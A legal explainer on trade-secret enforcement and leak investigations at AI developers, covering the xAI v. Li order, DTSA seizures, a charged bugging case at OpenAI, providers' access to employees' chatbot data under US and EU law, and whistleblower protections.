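He could buy a new phone and open new accounts, as long as he moved nothing over from the old ones. He had to answer written questions and produce documents within seven days, and give sworn testimony within ten. Lin also barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor, and from discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer held its information.

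That last condition gave xAI a good deal of control over when Li could work again. The Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't let judges stop someone from taking a job merely because of what he knows, and California law generally protects people's freedom to change employers. A ban that lasts only until stolen files are gone is easier to defend than a general ban, but a company has little reason to confirm quickly that they are gone. A fixed deadline for that confirmation would solve this problem.

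Lin limited the search to devices and accounts that Li had created or accessed since he joined xAI. This would exclude an old laptop he had not used since then, but probably not much else, since he had signed xAI's confidentiality agreement in February 2024 and most people use their email account every day. If Li wanted to protect messages to his lawyers, he had to list them and provide the rest another way, for example through an outside examiner who would redact the protected parts.

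The order covered devices "currently accessible by Li", which could include a computer belonging to someone he lived with. It did not specifically protect other people's photographs or messages. A developer that asks for a similar order could propose that a neutral examiner search for named files and withhold everything else from the company.

Li could also object under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to give evidence against themselves. Passwords or a list of hiding places could help prosecutors. Lin gave him one day to say which parts of the order he refused to obey on this ground, and asked both sides for written arguments by 8 September. She thought the bans on using and deleting data didn't raise a Fifth Amendment problem. An employer that also reports a suspect to the police may therefore slow its own lawsuit, because the suspect then has a stronger reason to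 stay silent.

The order was due to expire on 7 October 2025, the date of a hearing on a longer injunction. It did not settle whether Li had stolen anything, and no final ruling on that question is publicly known. xAI sued OpenAI separately in September 2025. In February 2026 Judge Lin dismissed xAI's first complaint because it had not plausibly alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to amend it.

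A court can issue an order against an employee's new employer. In April 2026 a federal judge in California barred an AI data company from using, disclosing or destroying information it had allegedly obtained by interviewing and hiring a competitor's employee, according to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026).

### Seizure without warning

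The Defend Trade Secrets Act also lets a federal judge order officers to seize property before its holder knows about the lawsuit, but only in "extraordinary circumstances". The employer must show, in a sworn statement, that:

- the suspect would evade or ignore an ordinary order
- she would destroy, move or hide the material if she had warning
- she actually has both the trade secret and the property to be seized
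- the employer will probably prove that she obtained or used the secret improperly
- it would otherwise suffer immediate and irreparable harm

The developer must describe what officers should seize and, as far as it reasonably can, where they will find it. The harm the developer would suffer without a seizure must also substantially outweigh any harm to third parties, which gives some protection to a family that shares the computer. Officers carry out the seizure without the developer, the court keeps the material, and a hearing follows within seven days. The employee can claim damages for a wrongful or excessive seizure.

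Judges have seldom used this power. In 2016 a New York judge used it against a former employee of a finance firm who had ignored the court's earlier order. The changed password that xAI described might have helped the company argue that Li would evade an order. But seizing a phone doesn't secure a cloud account, which its owner can open from anywhere, so an order to hand over passwords is more useful for such accounts.

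In England, a judge can order an employee to let a search party into her home. The employer must show an extremely strong initial case, a risk of very serious harm, clear evidence that she has incriminating material, and a real possibility that she would destroy it. An independent solicitor supervises the search. The employer's staff may not force the door, because she can refuse entry, though she then risks prison for contempt of court.

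### Going to the police

A company can report a suspected theft at any time. The police generally need a warrant to search a home, phone or private account, and a judge grants one if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime there. The FBI used a warrant to search Ding's accounts.

Once a company reports a case, prosecutors decide what to charge and when, and their filings may make the theft public. The company's investigators also need to be careful about taking instructions from law enforcement, because a court may treat a search done at its direction as the government's own and apply constitutional limits to it.

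### The recorder behind the television

In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, under the Wiretap Act with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. The account that follows is the prosecutors' allegation, and no court has found him guilty.

According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder on 30 September in an executive conference room in San Francisco, where executives discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. The recorder was plugged into a USB port on the back of a television and hidden in toilet paper. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it around 28 September.

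The room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near it. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that this happened on ten days in September, while *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports about half a dozen occasions. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which the FBI says recorded him checking behind the television on 5 October.

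He also left a bag unattended in a printer room that day. Security staff opened it, found his wallet, his identity card and a second recording board, and removed the board. After collecting the bag, he reported several items stolen, including a credit card and about $500. Gioino quotes his list, which doesn't mention a recording board.

Prosecutors rely on two sets of chatbot records. Between 17 August and 16 September, Alfozan allegedly asked a productivity tool at OpenAI about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives met outside partners. The tool was a work system, so OpenAI could search these queries like any other log.

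The second set of prompts came from a private account linked to Alfozan's wife. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) says that between 24 and 30 September somebody used the account to ask about building, testing, hiding and remotely operating a recorder. Some prompts mentioned the discovered recorder's MAC address, a number that identifies a device on a network. The FBI attributes the prompts to Alfozan because the account referred to his own chatbot account and shared internet addresses and other identifiers with it. The complaint doesn't charge his wife.

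Published accounts of the complaint don't name the chatbot or explain how the FBI got her account's records. OpenAI says it "used our models to understand the device and where it had come from", which is ambiguous. If the chatbot was ChatGPT, OpenAI might have searched customers' conversations for the device's MAC address. The FBI might equally have used a warrant to get the records from OpenAI or another company.

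OpenAI dismissed Alfozan and said it had no sign that he had improperly taken weights, code or customer data. Investigators couldn't recover or decrypt any files from the recorder's memory card, so nobody has shown that it captured a conversation. His lawyer told the BBC that the allegations seemed "wholly out of character".

In October Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan to stay in jail because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On 24 November Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) quotes the defence as saying prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or was an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. By 3 December they were asking to return him to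 jail, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

### When the employer runs the chatbot

An engineer at OpenAI may use ChatGPT at home, and one at Google very likely has a private Gmail account. Their partners and children may use these services too. The employer then holds private data that any other company would need consent or a court's help to see.

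The Stored Communications Act does not stop Google from opening a Gmail message on its own servers, but it generally forbids providers that serve the public from disclosing the contents to anyone else. However, a provider may disclose a message with the user's consent, to protect its own rights or property, or to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a risk of death or serious injury.

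The exception that lets a provider disclose messages to protect its property more naturally covers stopping fraud against the service. A provider could argue that it also covers giving a suspected thief's messages to the FBI, but a court might not extend it to every leaked document. A warrant is safer for everyone because an independent judge has checked the reasons for it.

Acting on threats of violence is easier to justify than acting on a leaked training recipe, which is rarely a comparable emergency. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026) reports that OpenAI's warning about a user's alleged threats against his former girlfriend led to an FBI referral and his arrest. Anthropic reported another user's alleged threats to police in Florida, according to IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026). These cases show that both companies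 can find worrying conversations and pass them on.

It is also unclear whether the 1986 act fully covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people and services that store or process customers' data. The act bars the second group from disclosing contents only if the provider is not allowed to use them for other purposes. A company that trains its models on conversations might fall outside that rule.

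Whether the Stored Communications Act stops a developer from reading emails can depend on who runs the email service. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), Apple wanted to know who had leaked details of an unreleased product to several websites, so it subpoenaed the company that handled email for one of them. A California appeals court blocked the subpoena because the act doesn't let providers disclose messages in response to civil subpoenas. The act would not have stopped Apple from looking at the messages if the site had used an email service run by Apple.

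In 2012, Microsoft searched the Hotmail account of a blogger who had received leaked Windows code, to find out who had leaked it. The search led to an employee, who later pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. Microsoft said that its terms of service allowed the search and that courts don't issue orders for a company to search itself. When the search became public in 2014, customers objected strongly. Microsoft promised to refer such cases to law enforcement in future instead of inspecting private content itself, and added the promise to its privacy statement.

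Other policies give providers more discretion. OpenAI's and Anthropic's have allowed the companies to use or disclose personal data to prevent illegal activity and to protect their rights, property or safety. Google's has similar wording. In a lawsuit over ChatGPT users' privacy, OpenAI argued that its terms "expressly inform users" that it may disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

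A judge might not accept that such wording covers a leak investigation. In another suit, users say that people at outside companies review millions of conversations and that OpenAI therefore misled them about privacy (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). If an engineer's husband accepted the terms to plan a holiday and her employer then read his chats, he would have at least as much reason to complain. In California, he could also rely on his constitutional right to privacy.

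The clearest rule is for a developer to treat customer data as if another company held it. Its insider-risk team should have no access to that data and should request it only through a court or the police. If the safety team finds a threat in an employee's private chat, it should follow the same procedure as for any other customer. This rule will occasionally slow an investigation, but at OpenAI the cameras, the second recorder and the work tool would have given investigators a good deal of information without customer data.

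An employer may still obtain an employee's private chatbot conversations through a lawsuit. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) summarises Washington Post reporting that police and opponents in civil cases seek chatbot records. A judge can order an employee to produce relevant conversations from her own account, though she can first object that the demand is too broad.

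### The European position

Under the GDPR, a company that collects data for one purpose generally can't reuse it for an incompatible one. A chatbot provider collects a customer's prompts to answer them and keep the service safe. Searching them to investigate his wife's conduct as an employee of the provider is a different purpose. The search could have serious consequences for both of them, and he would hardly expect it. A sentence about "protecting our rights" in a privacy policy is unlikely to change that.

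The company could argue that it has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets. It would then have to show that the search was necessary even though it could have asked the police to investigate instead. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a commercial company can't in principle treat helping the police to detect crimes as its own legitimate interest when it collects users' data. Separate EU rules on confidential communications protect webmail and messaging apps, but they probably don't cover chatbots because they concern messages between people.

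Britain is somewhat more permissive. Its 2025 data act lists detecting and investigating crime among the interests that a company doesn't have to weigh against a person's rights. The search must still be necessary, and the provision doesn't cover the many leaks that break a contract but aren't crimes. Swiss law bars a company from using data for a purpose that people could not have recognised when it was collected, though an overriding interest can justify an exception.

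### When the leak is a report

Suppose an engineer believes her company has hidden a dangerous test result. She emails a test report from her work laptop to a lawyer, who sends it in confidence to California's attorney general. The company's software flags the email as a leak and logs it the same way it would if she had sent the report to a competitor, but several laws may protect her.

| Law | Whom she may tell | Main condition | What it forbids or prevents |
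|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | A lawyer or government official in confidence, or a court under seal | She does it solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law | Holding her liable under trade-secrets law for the disclosure |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets | The information concerns a possible breach of securities law | Impeding her, including by threatening to enforce a secrecy agreement |
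| California's SB 53 | The attorney general, a federal authority, or managers and certain colleagues who can act on it | Her job includes managing critical safety risks, and she reasonably believes there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act | Banning or punishing the report |
| EU whistleblower directive | The company's reporting channel or a public authority, and in some cases the public | She reasonably believes the information is true and concerns a breach of EU law that the directive covers | Retaliating against her, or revealing her identity without a legal reason |

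The trade-secrets act doesn't protect an employee who reveals a trade secret on social media or to a journalist. It also doesn't excuse breaking into files she had no right to open, and she could find it hard to justify copying an entire repository to prove a point in one report. Employers must mention the protection the act does give in secrecy agreements with staff and contractors. If they don't, they can't claim extra damages or lawyers' fees under the act from anyone they failed to tell.

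SB 53's whistleblower protections mainly cover employees responsible for managing safety risks. A chip engineer may have to rely on an older Californian law that protects employees in general when they report suspected breaches of law to a government body or a manager. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for safety staff and to send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern.

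In the EU, the whistleblower directive has applied to reports about breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. An employee may go public if she has reported a breach to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. The EU's trade secrets directive also protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Britain has its own whistleblowing law. Switzerland has no whistleblowing statute for private companies and generally expects employees to go to their employer first.

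### How a leak hunt can break the law

A company can break these rules before it punishes anyone. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without permission from its lawyers. The SEC knew of no one whom the warning had stopped from coming to it. Leak investigators often want the same promise of silence, so their forms should state clearly that staff may still talk to regulators.

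In July 2024, whistleblowers made a similar complaint about OpenAI. They asked the SEC to investigate the company's staff agreements, which they said required employees to get permission before giving information to regulators. OpenAI said that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

Trying to identify a whistleblower can be an offence in itself. In 2016 Jes Staley, then head of Barclays, asked the bank's security team to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a senior recruit. British regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, and New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million. An AI developer's security team would have much better tools for such a search, including behaviour analytics and records of who opened which file.

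An anonymous reporting channel needs to hide the reporter's identity from the insider-risk team as well. If the reporting page is on the company's network, a log may identify the reporter by showing that only one person opened the page in the minutes before a complaint arrived. The company could have an outside provider run the page and could tell staff to use a private device.

In the engineer's case, someone independent of both the security team and her managers should look at the flagged email first. A lawyer could check who received it and whether it looks like a protected report before anyone else learns the sender's name. If it looks like one, the company may still investigate whether she took other files, but it shouldn't question her about what she told the attorney general.

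A company that dismisses a safety researcher for leaking should expect people to ask whether the researcher was reporting a danger. In early October 2026, OpenAI defended firing three safety researchers, citing a "breach of trust", while the researchers denied wrongdoing, according to Bot Mutiny. Under SB 53, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Dated records showing that the company suspected her of something else before she reported would help it prove this.
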